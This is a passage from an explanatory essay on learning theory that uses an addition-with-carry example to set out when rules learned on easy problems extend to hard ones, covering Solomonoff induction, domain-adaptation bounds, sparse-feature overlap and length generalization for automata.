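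The theorem shows that a belief in simplicity can't be derived from the training data alone, but it doesn't show that the belief is mistaken. Weighting all functions equally is itself a strong assumption, because nearly all functions are patternless tables, and hardly anyone thinks the world is like that.

### Has simplicity not worked before?

The past success of simple rules is a reason to expect them to extrapolate on the next problem only if the learner starts with a bias about how problems relate. People usually defend simplicity by citing that success in physics, engineering and everyday life, but Ebtekar and colleagues reply that learning which bias to have is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with its own function from $n$ inputs to $k$ answers, and the learner has seen the complete functions for the first $m$. If we number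 the possible functions, "which function belongs to problem $i$?" is itself a single function to learn, with $k^n$ possible answers for each problem. By the earlier theorem, each of these answers is correct for the next problem in equally many of the remaining possibilities. Without a starting bias, then, even complete knowledge of the past problems does not favour any function for the next one.

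The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day the creatures are given a number, and those that do not return it unchanged die. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. If the first generation contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive a new number on the fourth day. Selection changes the proportions of the functions just as Bayes' rule would, with the proportions in the first generation as the prior. In real biology, functions that simple chemical or genetic machinery can compute were presumably more common from the start.

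One can answer the argument by assuming that problems come from a common source, so that a bias that worked well on many past problems will probably work well on the next. This is reasonable, but it is the i.i.d. assumption again, applied to whole problems instead of instances. It is also least secure for problems harder than any whose answers people have been able to check, which is where they most want to extrapolate.

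### The case for Solomonoff induction

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs a starting bias and then argue for a particular one. Ray Solomonoff proposed *Solomonoff induction* in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually produce more output. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Ebtekar's co-author Marcus Hutter, presents it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

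The 2026 paper adds an *information vantage point*, a universal computer together with everything the learner can already look up, such as installed software and a copy of the web. The length of a program then measures how hard something is to reach from that vantage point. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that downloads it is short, and for a reader who knows the play its title is enough. The bias is therefore towards predictors that are accessible to the learner rather than simple in an absolute sense.

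Let $q$ be the background information, $M^q$ the mixture that uses it, $x$ the observed sequence, and $p$ the program of a rival predictor $\mu_p$. The loss $L$ of a predictor is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident mistake is expensive. The main theorem says that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le \mathrm{MI}^q(p : x) + \text{constant},$$

where $\mathrm{MI}^q(p : x)$ is the information that the rival's program contains about the data beyond what is in $q$. A program with next year's sports results written into it would win easily. But a second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to produce such information, even with the help of random numbers. So no predictor that the learner could realistically get hold of will do much better than $M^q$.

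This argument is about our options and does not require the world to be simple. A companion result shows that if the data come from a computable random process, the expected loss of $M^q$ exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most the complexity of the process, given $q$. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this result the weaker of the two, because what we can look up constrains the predictors we can build but not the world. They say that we cannot be sure $M^q$ will predict accurately.

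In the addition task, the information in $q$ may reverse the odds. If $q$ includes an ordinary programming language, where addition with carrying is a single symbol, the learner will favour the right rule, but only because the people who wrote the language already knew how to carry. On the imaginary islanders' computers, the plus sign would drop the carry, so the learner would favour the wrong rule, and the theorem would still hold. For hard problems that nobody has solved, the available information may contain no hint of the right rule.

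Without the hint, the theorem does not rule out the billion-to-one mistake. Suppose the mixture gives columnwise addition a weight of $2^{-60}$ and ordinary addition a weight of $2^{-90}$, and that no other rule survives the easy problems. The mixture loses 60 bits while it learns to answer the easy problems and another 30 at the first carry, where it gave the correct answer a probability of about a billionth. The total is 90 bits, which is within the theorem's limit for a rival whose program takes 90 bits. A limit on total loss is useful mainly when the learner sees the answers to hard problems as it goes along.

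The theorem also covers only this logarithmic loss. Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails if loss is measured by counting wrong answers, which is how error is defined here. For any predictor, there is a sequence on which every guess it makes is wrong, while either the rule that always guesses 0 or the rule that always guesses 1 is right at least half the time. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because no computer can construct one for $M^q$.

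They suggest using the ideal more modestly, to diagnose failures. An image classifier may learn to tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If $M^q$ would avoid this mistake with the same data, there is room for a better algorithm. If it would make the same mistake, the remedy is to find and supply the further data or assumptions that lead people to the right answer.

### What the critics say

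Ebtekar and colleagues name four critics of the gold-standard view: Simon McGregor, Herrmann (whose objection to the Occam theorem came up earlier), Neth and Sterkenburg. Neth argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction are incompatible. Its supporters reply to the complaint that it depends on the choice of machine by saying that predictions from different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. They reply to the complaint that it is uncomputable by saying that it can be approximated. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which can be constructed by always choosing the next bit to be the one that is less likely under the approximation. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then their predictions are not guaranteed ever to agree.

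Even under the exact version of convergence, two learners who see an endless stream of carry-free sums can come to agree about everything they expect to see and still disagree about a sum that requires a carry, which neither expects.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The method is reliable in the long run because its mixture gives some weight to every candidate, and the same family of predictors can be defined without mentioning short programs. He argues that the advice to approximate the method is also very weak, because any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitably chosen machine, and every approximation loses the long-run guarantee that made the ideal attractive. The vantage point partly answers the objection about machines, since it ties the choice of machine to the information a learner has, but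 it does not make that choice correct for problems whose answers lie outside that information.

Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to work on neural networks. Mingard and colleagues set the weights of small networks at random and recorded which function of seven bits each one computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The number of functions grows with complexity, but in one type of network the preference for simple functions was strong enough to cancel this growth. When the true function was simple, that network, trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, did much better on the other 64 than a network with a weaker preference. When the true function was very complex, both did badly. These tests used randomly chosen inputs, not harder ones, so they show that a bias towards simplicity can improve predictions within one distribution. Mingard and colleagues see a similarity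 to Solomonoff induction and suggest exploring it. Sterkenburg finds the bias itself interesting but thinks that calling it an approximation to a universal ideal explains little. He would rather ask which kinds of data this bias suits and which it does not.

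## Guarantees from overlap between easy and hard problems

One can assume that the hard problems overlap with the training problems, instead of assuming that the true rule is simple. If they overlap enough, a rule that often fails on the hard problems must also fail on some of the training problems, and a large enough sample will probably include one of those failures. Several theorems make this precise. Some require whole problems to recur, while others require only the parts of a problem that a rule uses to recur.

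### A few hard problems in the training data

Suppose a share $a$ of the training problems comes from the hard distribution and the rest have no carries. This mixture is now the easy distribution. A rule's error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the parts:

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) = (1-a)\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{no carry}}(h) + a\,\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) \;\ge\; a\,\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h).$$

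Dividing by $a$ gives a guarantee for hard problems:

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)}{a}.$$

Dividing by $a$ makes the bound weak when $a$ is small. If 1% of the training problems have carries, a 60-bit rule with a certificate of 0.46% from 10,000 examples could still be wrong on up to 46% of the problems with carries. For a 90-bit rule such as ordinary addition, the limit is 67%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a certificate of 0.05% on the mixture, which takes $(90 \times 0.693 + 4.6)/0.0005$, or about 134,000 examples.

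About 1,340 of those examples contain a carry. Training on only 1,340 problems from the hard distribution would also give a 90-bit rule an Occam bound of 5% error on that distribution. The carry-free problems, 99% of the training set, add nothing to the guarantee about hard ones. The only advantage of including them is that nobody has to sort the problems into easy and hard.

A learner may do far better than these limits. Columnwise addition gets every carry problem wrong, so it fits 10,000 problems from the mixture only if none of them has a carry, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{43}$. The 46% limit is much looser because it must hold simultaneously for every 60-bit rule, and there can be about a billion billion of those.

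The carry problems in training may also differ in their relative frequencies from those in use. The weight ratio handles this general case. Aaronson and colleagues use a version from 2012 that ignores very small sets of instances. For a target error $e$, it is

$$\rho(e) = \min_{B:\;\Pr_{D_{\text{hard}}}[B]\,\ge\, e}\; \frac{\Pr_{D_{\text{easy}}}[B]}{\Pr_{D_{\text{hard}}}[B]},$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of instances that have a probability of at least $e$ in use. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) Now let $B$ be the set on which some rule is wrong. If the rule's hard error is at least $e$, its error in training is at least $\rho(e)\,e$, so it fits $m$ training examples with probability at most $\exp(-\rho(e)\,e\,m)$. The rest of the Occam proof goes through unchanged. With probability at least $1-d$, every rule of at most $L$ bits that fits the sample has a hard error below $e$,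 provided that

$$m \ge \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{\rho(e)\,e}.$$

Aaronson and colleagues prove the same result with the VC dimension in place of the description length.

The ratio depends on the target error because a guarantee of 5% error is possible even with some gaps in the training data. Suppose training leaves out the sums in which all five columns carry, which make up 4.3% of the hard distribution. A rule that fails on 5% of hard problems must also fail on some that training can include, so the guarantee is still possible. But if the other carry problems still make up 1% of training, the weight ratio drops from 1% to 0.14%, and the number of examples needed rises from 134,000 to about 965,000. For a target of 4%, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough.

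Another way to use overlap is to reweight the training problems. The *density ratio* $w(x)$ is the probability of an instance $x$ in use divided by its probability in training. If the training support includes the whole hard support, then

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{easy}}}\big[\,w(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the rule is wrong on $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is an exact equation, so one can estimate the hard error by weighting each training mistake by $w(x)$. In the 1% mixture, $w$ is 100 for a carry problem and 0 for any other, so the estimate rests on the same small share of the sample as before.

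In the original addition task, the weight ratio is zero for every target error, and computing the density ratio on any hard instance would require dividing by zero.

### Using disagreement on unlabelled hard problems

Hard problems are often easy to collect even when their answers are not. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that uses such unlabelled problems. Draw two rules independently from the posterior $Q$. Let $\mathrm{dis}_D(Q)$ be the probability that they give different answers to an instance from $D$, and let $\mathrm{joint}_D(Q)$ be the probability that both are wrong. For yes-or-no problems, exactly one of two disagreeing rules is wrong, so

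$$\mathrm{err}_D(Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_D(Q) + \mathrm{joint}_D(Q).$$

Two rules can also disagree when both are wrong. The right side is then an upper limit on the error rather than its exact value, which is enough for the bound.

Anyone with unlabelled hard problems can estimate the disagreement on them, because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. The joint error does, and only the training problems have labels. To get from one distribution to the other, let $\beta$ be the largest density ratio anywhere in the training support. Within that support, no instance is more than $\beta$ times as common in use as in training, so the joint error there grows by at most a factor of $\beta$. Outside it, training provides no information. The bound covers that region with a separate term $\eta$, which is the probability that a hard instance falls there times the worst error that any candidate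 rule has on such instances. Adding the pieces gives

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{dis}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) + \beta\cdot \mathrm{joint}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q) + \eta.$$

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one rule, the disagreement is zero and the joint error is that rule's error. In the 1% mixture, $\beta$ is 100 and $\eta$ is zero, so the bound reduces to the error divided by $a$.

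Germain and colleagues in fact prove a family of bounds with a parameter $q$. They replace the largest density ratio by an average,

$$\beta_q = \big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{easy}}}[\,w(x)^q\,]\big)^{1/q},$$

and raise the joint error to the power $1 - 1/q$. (In full generality, the ratio compares instances together with their labels.) The version above is the limit as $q$ goes to infinity. A smaller $q$ helps when a handful of instances have enormous ratios that would otherwise dominate. In the mixture, all carry problems have the same ratio, so a smaller $q$ makes matters worse: with a joint error of 0.05%, the middle term is 5% in the limit but 22% for $q = 2$.

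The bound also has a version that can be computed from samples. An example is ordinary addition at 90 bits, with 134,000 labelled problems from the mixture, the same number of unlabelled hard problems, and a failure probability of 1%. With the theorem's free constants set to suit a rule without errors, the limit on hard error is about 9.8%. This is roughly twice the 5% from the weight-ratio bound, mostly because the KL divergence from the prior is counted twice, once for each of the two rules drawn.

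When no training problem has a carry, every hard problem lies outside the training support, and the middle term disappears. If the candidates include columnwise addition, $\eta$ is 100%, so the bound is vacuous for every posterior, even one that puts all its weight on ordinary addition.

Germain and colleagues assume that the region outside the support is small. Since neither $\eta$ nor $\beta$ depends on the posterior, a learning algorithm can leave out $\eta$ and tune $\beta$, as theirs does. This is a sensible way to choose a posterior, but bounding the hard error requires values for both. If the correct answers are the same in training and in use, one could try to estimate both from unlabelled problems.

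The disagreement term can still warn that training has not determined the answers to hard problems. With the earlier posterior, spread over a billion tables of digits for columns that reach ten, two randomly drawn rules disagree on any hard problem with probability at least 90%, so a few unlabelled carry problems would reveal the disagreement. But if a learner settles on columnwise addition alone, disagreement is zero on every problem, even though the learner gets every carry problem wrong.

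Another bound in the longer 2017 paper by Germain and colleagues makes the same weakness easy to see:

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) \le \mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q) + \tfrac12\,\big|\mathrm{dis}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) - \mathrm{dis}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q)\big| + \big|\mathrm{joint}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) - \mathrm{joint}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q)\big|.$$

For columnwise addition, the first two terms are zero and the third is 1. Everything one can measure without labels for the hard problems looks perfect. Germain and colleagues write that in practice they assume the third term is low and neglect it.

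### Comparing the distributions only where candidate rules differ

The weight ratio considers every possible set of instances, including sets that have nothing to do with the mistakes a learner could make. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead start with a fixed class $H$ of candidate rules and compare the distributions only on sets where two of these candidates disagree. Their *$H\Delta H$-divergence* is

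$$d_{H\Delta H} = 2\max_{h,\,h' \in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{easy}}}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{hard}}}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|.$$

It is zero if every pair of candidates disagrees equally often on the two distributions. It reaches its maximum of 2 if some pair always agrees on one distribution and always disagrees on the other.

The second quantity in the theorem is the *joint error* of the best single rule. (It is unrelated to the joint error of two rules in the PAC-Bayes bound.) Let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions, and let $\lambda$ be that sum:

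$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\big[\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) + \mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)\big].$$

Every rule $h$ in the class then satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.$$

The proof has three steps. If $h$ is wrong on a hard instance, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the hard error of $h$ is at most the hard error of $h^*$ plus the probability of disagreement on hard instances. By the definition of the divergence, this probability exceeds the probability of disagreement on easy instances by at most half the divergence. When the rules disagree on an easy instance, at least one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement on easy instances is at most the sum of their easy errors. Combining these bounds gives the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem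 for yes-or-no problems, but these steps work for any number of possible answers.

This bound can give a guarantee even when the two supports are disjoint. Suppose the class contains only ordinary addition and a rule that treats a 9 in the last column as an 8. The two rules disagree on 3.6% of carry-free problems and 19.8% of problems with a carry, so half the divergence is 16.2 percentage points. Ordinary addition makes no errors on either kind of problem, so $\lambda$ is zero. The error rate of any rule in this class is therefore at most 16.2 percentage points higher on hard problems than on easy ones, even though the training data contains no carries.

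The bound is also loose in this example. A few hundred carry-free problems would almost certainly rule out the misreading rule and leave only ordinary addition, whose error on hard problems is zero. The bound would still be 16.2%, because the divergence is computed over every pair of rules in the class, including pairs in which the data have already ruled out one rule.

If the class also contains columnwise addition, the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee. Ordinary and columnwise addition agree on every easy problem and disagree on every hard one, so the divergence is 2, its maximum. The joint error is still zero, but the theorem's upper limit on hard-problem error is now at least 100% for every rule. That limit is exact for columnwise addition, but useless for ordinary addition, which gets every hard problem right. Getting a guarantee from this theorem requires excluding columnwise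 addition before training, which is an assumption about the true rule.

One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled problems. Ben-David and colleagues show that this amounts to training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. The better the best such classifier does, the larger the divergence. By contrast, no finite sample is enough in general to accurately estimate an ordinary distance between distributions, which compares the probabilities of all sets. In the addition task, that distance would also be at its maximum for any class of rules, since the supports are disjoint.

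The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For a class of VC dimension $v$ and $m'$ unlabelled problems from each distribution, it adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m') + \ln(2/d)}{m'}}$$

to the bound. With a VC dimension of 10 and a failure probability of 1%, this is 57 percentage points for 10,000 problems and still about 7 for a million.

Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels for hard problems. Such terms are common in the field, and *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks 16 of the 24 groups of bounds it lists as containing a term that one cannot estimate. The survey also discusses a later measure, the discrepancy distance, which gives tighter bounds in some cases. When error is measured by counting mistakes, this distance equals half the $H\Delta H$-divergence, so it is also at its maximum for the two addition rules.

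Aaronson and colleagues object that the divergence is almost never small in the cases people care about. Changing one irrelevant pixel in a photograph can be enough to maximize it, because any reasonably rich class contains two rules that differ only in how they treat that pixel.

### Which conditions are not enough

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show that no algorithm can succeed under the most popular weaker assumptions, even with any number of labelled easy instances and unlabelled hard instances. They consider three conditions: a small divergence, a small joint error $\lambda$, and *covariate shift*, which means that only the frequencies of the instances change between training and use, not their correct answers.

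Covariate shift and a small joint error do not together guarantee low error on hard instances. The addition task satisfies both conditions, yet the earlier argument about two possible true rules still applies to it. The theorem extends that argument to very general classes of yes-or-no rules. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is a true rule for which, with probability at least one half, the learner errs on at least half of the hard instances.

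Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. Suppose the instances are evenly spaced points on a line, and each candidate rule answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The easy distribution uses every second point, where the correct answer is always 0, and the hard distribution uses the points in between. Two threshold rules disagree only on an interval, and any interval contains nearly the same share of easy points as of hard ones, so the divergence is close to zero. But the correct answers at the hard points could be all 0 or all 1, and by the same argument, any learner must do badly in at least one of these cases. If the answers at the hard points are all 1, no threshold rule does well on both distributions, and the joint error is close to 1.

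By the bound in the previous section, a small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for a guarantee, and the assumption of covariate shift then adds nothing. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". Yet it is the assumption people most readily make about hard problems, because the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on whether the sum occurs in training.

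These constructions use disjoint supports, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that they would lead to the same conclusions if the missing points had a tiny probability in training. When there are far more possible instances than examples, the learner will hardly ever see the same instance in both samples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that this difficulty persists under much stronger assumptions. Even if the two distributions are closely related and a small class contains a rule that is right on the hard problems, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible instances grows. The weight-ratio theorem avoids this by requiring a short rule to be right on both distributions. Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the examples can be unlabelled in certain settings.

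The impossibility paper warns about reweighting when the learner has to guess the weights from which training instances lie close to the hard ones. Let the instances be numbers from 0 to 1, with the same threshold rules as before. Training draws them uniformly, and the correct answer in training is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The hard instances all lie above 0.9. Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.7, which gets 10% of the training distribution wrong and answers 0 to every hard instance. Reweighting towards the hard region moves the threshold to 1, so the rule answers 1 to every hard instance. This reduces the hard error from 100% to zero if the correct answer for the hard instances is 1, as it is for their neighbours in training, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer is 0. The learner can't tell which case it is in, because the labelled training data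 and the unlabelled hard data are the same in both.

### Overlap on the relevant features only

People often expect a rule to work on new problems that resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, even if no complete problem recurs. Aaronson and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They describe each instance by $n$ features, such as pixels or the answers to a questionnaire, and call a rule *$k$-sparse* if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $A$ be the set of features that the learned rule $h$ or the true rule $f$ uses. If both rules are $k$-sparse, $A$ contains at most $2k$ features.

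Suppose that the true rule is $k$-sparse and answers yes or no, and that the number of training examples is at least

$$m \ge C\;\frac{v + k\log n}{e}\;\log\frac{1}{d\,e},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the rules allowed on any $k$ features and $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-d$, every $k$-sparse rule that fits the sample has an error of at most $e$ on every distribution that gives the features in $A$ the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way at all. The two distributions may even have no instance in common.

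Because $h$ and $f$ depend only on the features in $A$, those features determine whether the two rules disagree. The features have the same distribution in training and in use, so the rules disagree equally often in both. The hard error therefore equals the easy error, and an ordinary bound for a single distribution, which limits the easy error, also limits the hard error.

The term $k \log n$ arises because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. Naming 10 features out of a million takes about 200 bits. With 10,000 examples, those bits raise the Occam bound on the error rate by only about 1.4 percentage points.

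The condition includes the learned rule's features because overlap on the true rule's features is not enough. The learner may have picked up an extra feature that never varied in training, like the corner pixel in the photograph example. People can check the condition for the learned rule, at least in principle, by looking up which features it uses and comparing their distributions on easy problems and unlabelled hard ones. They cannot do this for the true rule because they don't know which features it uses. Different rules that fit the same sample can also have guarantees for different sets of hard distributions.

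Aaronson and colleagues apply the theorem to Goodman's puzzle. The features are the time and the type of stone (emerald or sapphire), and the task is to say whether the stone is green or blue. With $k = 1$, the rule that emeralds are green is a candidate, but the rule that they are "grue" is not, because it depends on both features. The learned and true rules then use only the type of stone, so the guarantee covers all future times. With $k = 2$, the grue rule is also a candidate and fits the data just as well. For that rule, $A$ includes the time, and future times don't overlap with past ones. The guarantee depends on the limit $k$, which someone sets before training, and on a list of features that includes "emerald" but not "grue".

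Two extensions relax the conditions. The features in $A$ need not have exactly the same distribution if their weight ratio is at least some number $r$. One then replaces $e$ by $r\,e$ in the sample size, just as in the theorem for whole instances, but now the ratio concerns only a few features. A further version allows for labels that no sparse rule fits perfectly. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error that a candidate can achieve, the rule with the fewest training mistakes satisfies

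$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + e,$$

where $\lambda$ is again the joint error, and $A$ contains the features of $h$ and of the candidate with the lowest joint error. Small imperfections become expensive here. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is 1%, $\lambda$ is 2% and $r$ is 10%, the limit on hard error is already 30% before adding $e$.

### Directions instead of features

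The list of features may itself be arbitrary. If someone rotates the coordinate system, a rule that depended on one coordinate may come to depend on all of them, although it is still the same rule. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in a similar way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also consider *subspace juntas*, rules of the form

$$h(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. Such a rule depends on an input of $n$ numbers only through $k$ weighted sums of them. In place of a set of features, $A$ is now the space spanned by the rows of the two matrices that belong to the learned and the true rule. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use once one projects them onto $A$, the same argument shows that the two errors are equal.

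This freedom costs many more examples. There are infinitely many directions to choose from, so the learner can't simply name the relevant ones. In one of the paper's examples, $g$ is a single fixed function that alternates between 0 and 1 along a line. On its own it has a VC dimension of zero, but once the learner may choose the direction of the line, the VC dimension becomes infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by restricting $g$ to combinations of $t$ polynomial inequalities of degree at most $\ell$, a class that includes many neural networks. The VC dimension is then at most

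$$2\left(kn + t\binom{k+\ell}{\ell}\right)\log\big(12\,t(\ell+1)\big).$$

With ten directions and a million inputs, $kn$ is 10 million, while the corresponding term for sparse rules, $k \log n$, is about 138. Aaronson and colleagues show that linear growth in $n$ is unavoidable, because even rules with a single direction and a single threshold have a VC dimension of $n$.

The version with directions also protects less against contrived rules. The exclusive or of two bits depends only on their sum, so a rule that switches its answer on one irrelevant bit may need only one direction, as the intended rule does. Ruling it out again requires restricting $g$ further, for instance to a single threshold.

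### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested the idea on survey data from the US Census Bureau. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 2024. They trained on 81,451 Californians and tested on 58,797 Texans, all from the 30 occupations most common in California. Each person had 711 columns of data, of which 287 came from the features that people normally use for this task. The model was a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns, turned into a probability) with a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. By varying the penalty over 17 settings, they obtained models that used anywhere from 8 to about 702 columns. A selection of their results, averaged over five random splits of the Californian data, shows the pattern. (Accuracy here gives equal weight to people above and below the income threshold.)

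| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 24 | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Beyond about 100 columns, held-out accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by more than nine points in Texas. Someone with only Californian data would have no reason to prefer the 102-column model to the 702-column one. The sparsest model was not the best in either state, so the result supports only a moderate preference for sparsity.

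The test does not confirm the theorem's condition. Aaronson and colleagues measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states, and found that models with more columns included some columns whose distributions differed more. But the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features, including those in the true rule, which nobody knows. They therefore describe the result as an association between sparsity and performance. Predicting incomes in Texas is also not obviously harder than in California, so the experiment tests a change in distribution more than a rise in difficulty.

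### Why a carry defeats the theorem

For the addition task, take the ten digits of a problem as its features and consider only the tens digit of the answer. Columnwise addition computes it from the two digits in the tens column. Ordinary addition also needs the two digits in the units column, to find out whether there is a carry. The set $A$ therefore contains four digits. (The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, but one can ask whether the tens digit is, say, a 6.)

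Neither of these two columns ever sums to ten or more in training, but at least one does in 73% of hard problems. The weight ratio for these four digits is therefore zero for any target error up to 73%, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any useful target. Columnwise addition gets the tens digit wrong in 47% of hard problems, those in which the units column sums to ten or more. A preference for sparse rules makes this worse because it favors columnwise addition, which uses two digits where ordinary addition uses four.

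Even the units digit of the sum has no guarantee, although both rules always get it right. It depends on the units digits of the two numbers, and 45 of the 100 possible pairs never occur in training. A rule could give any answers on those 45 pairs and still fit every carry-free sample.

Adding better features does not help either. A feature that records whether the units column reaches ten would make ordinary addition very easy to express, but it would have the same value in every training problem, so training would provide no evidence about what to do when it changes. The corner pixel is also constant in training, but the theorem can help there because the true rule ignores the pixel, and a learned rule only needs to ignore it too. With a carry, the correct answer depends on the new feature, so a rule that ignores it is wrong.

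## When short inputs determine the rule for all longer ones

Someone who practises on five-digit sums never meets a fifty-digit one, so the weight ratio between the two is zero. Yet people who learn to add on short sums can usually add long ones. For this kind of difficulty, a theorem shows that choosing the simplest rule that fits extrapolates to inputs of every length, provided the true rule is simple enough for short inputs to determine it completely. The theorem does not require the hard problems to overlap with the training problems.

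### The simplest rule that fits every short string

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) considers rules that answer yes or no to strings of zeros and ones of any length. The learner, called the *minimum-complexity interpolator*, receives the correct label of every string of up to $N$ symbols and returns the least complex rule that fits them all. Complexity can be any measure for which a computer can list the descriptions of rules from the least complex upwards, with only finitely many below any given level. If it is program length in bits, the learner follows the minimum description length principle for labels that some rule fits perfectly.

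Let $F_c$ be the set of all rules of complexity at most $c$. The *length complexity* of this set is the shortest length that tells all its members apart:

$$N(F_c) = \min\{\,n : \text{any two different rules in } F_c \text{ disagree on some string of length at most } n\,\}.$$

This number is always finite, because $F_c$ contains finitely many rules and any two different rules disagree on some string. By the theorem, if the true rule $f$ is in $F_c$, the learner returns exactly $f$ whenever $N$ is at least $N(F_c)$, and no learner can guarantee this for a smaller $N$.

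If $N$ is smaller, $F_c$ contains two different rules that agree on every string of up to $N$ symbols. As with ordinary and columnwise addition on carry-free problems, the training data can't show which rule is true, so any learner is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

Suppose $N$ is at least $N(F_c)$, and let $h$ be the rule the learner returns. The true rule $f$ fits the data, and the learner chooses the least complex rule that fits, so $h$ is no more complex than $f$. Both rules are therefore in $F_c$, and they agree on every string of up to $N$ symbols. Two different rules in $F_c$ would disagree on one of those strings, so $h$ and $f$ are the same rule.

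This conclusion is much stronger than an Occam bound because the learner has zero error on every distribution over strings of any length, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

The extrapolation comes from the limit on complexity. Once $N$ reaches $N(F_c)$, no other rule in $F_c$ matches the true rule on all strings up to length $N$ but differs on longer ones. Only one rule in $F_c$ then fits the data, so a learner that picked the *most* complex fitting rule in $F_c$ would also be right. Preferring simple rules again matters less, because it only spares the learner from having to know $c$.

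### Automata with five and twenty states

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. It outputs yes if it finishes in an accepting state. If complexity is the number of states $c$, Chen and colleagues prove that strings of length $2c-2$ are enough to determine the rule for all longer ones.

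To see why, take an automaton with $c \ge 2$ states, none of which can be removed without changing the labels it gives. Some string of at most $c-1$ symbols leads to each state, so strings of up to $c$ symbols use every transition. The learner can't see the states, but it can tell whether two strings lead to the same one by adding the same further symbols to both and comparing the labels. With no symbols added, the labels split the states into two groups, accepting and non-accepting. Each additional symbol allowed splits at least one group, until every state is in its own group. (If one round split nothing, no later round would either, and states that remained together could be merged.) Going from two groups to $c$ therefore takes at most $c-2$ added symbols, so the strings being compared have at most $c + (c-2) = 2c-2$ symbols in total.

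For five states, the learner needs the labels of all $2^9 - 1 = 511$ strings of up to eight symbols. Stopping at seven symbols would not be enough. One five-state automaton rejects strings of length 4, 9, 14 and so on, while another rejects strings of length 4, 8, 12 and so on. They agree on all 255 strings of up to seven symbols and first disagree at length eight.

For 20 states, the length is 38 and the number of strings is $2^{39} - 1$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$. Each additional state multiplies the number of strings by four.

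These lengths are short because an automaton needs states to count. One that changes its behaviour only after a thousand symbols needs about a thousand states. A computer program can store the number 1,000 in ten bits, and a far larger number in a few more. So if complexity is measured by program length, two rules within the limit may agree on all inputs up to a very great length and still differ on longer ones.

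### A bound that exists but that nobody can compute

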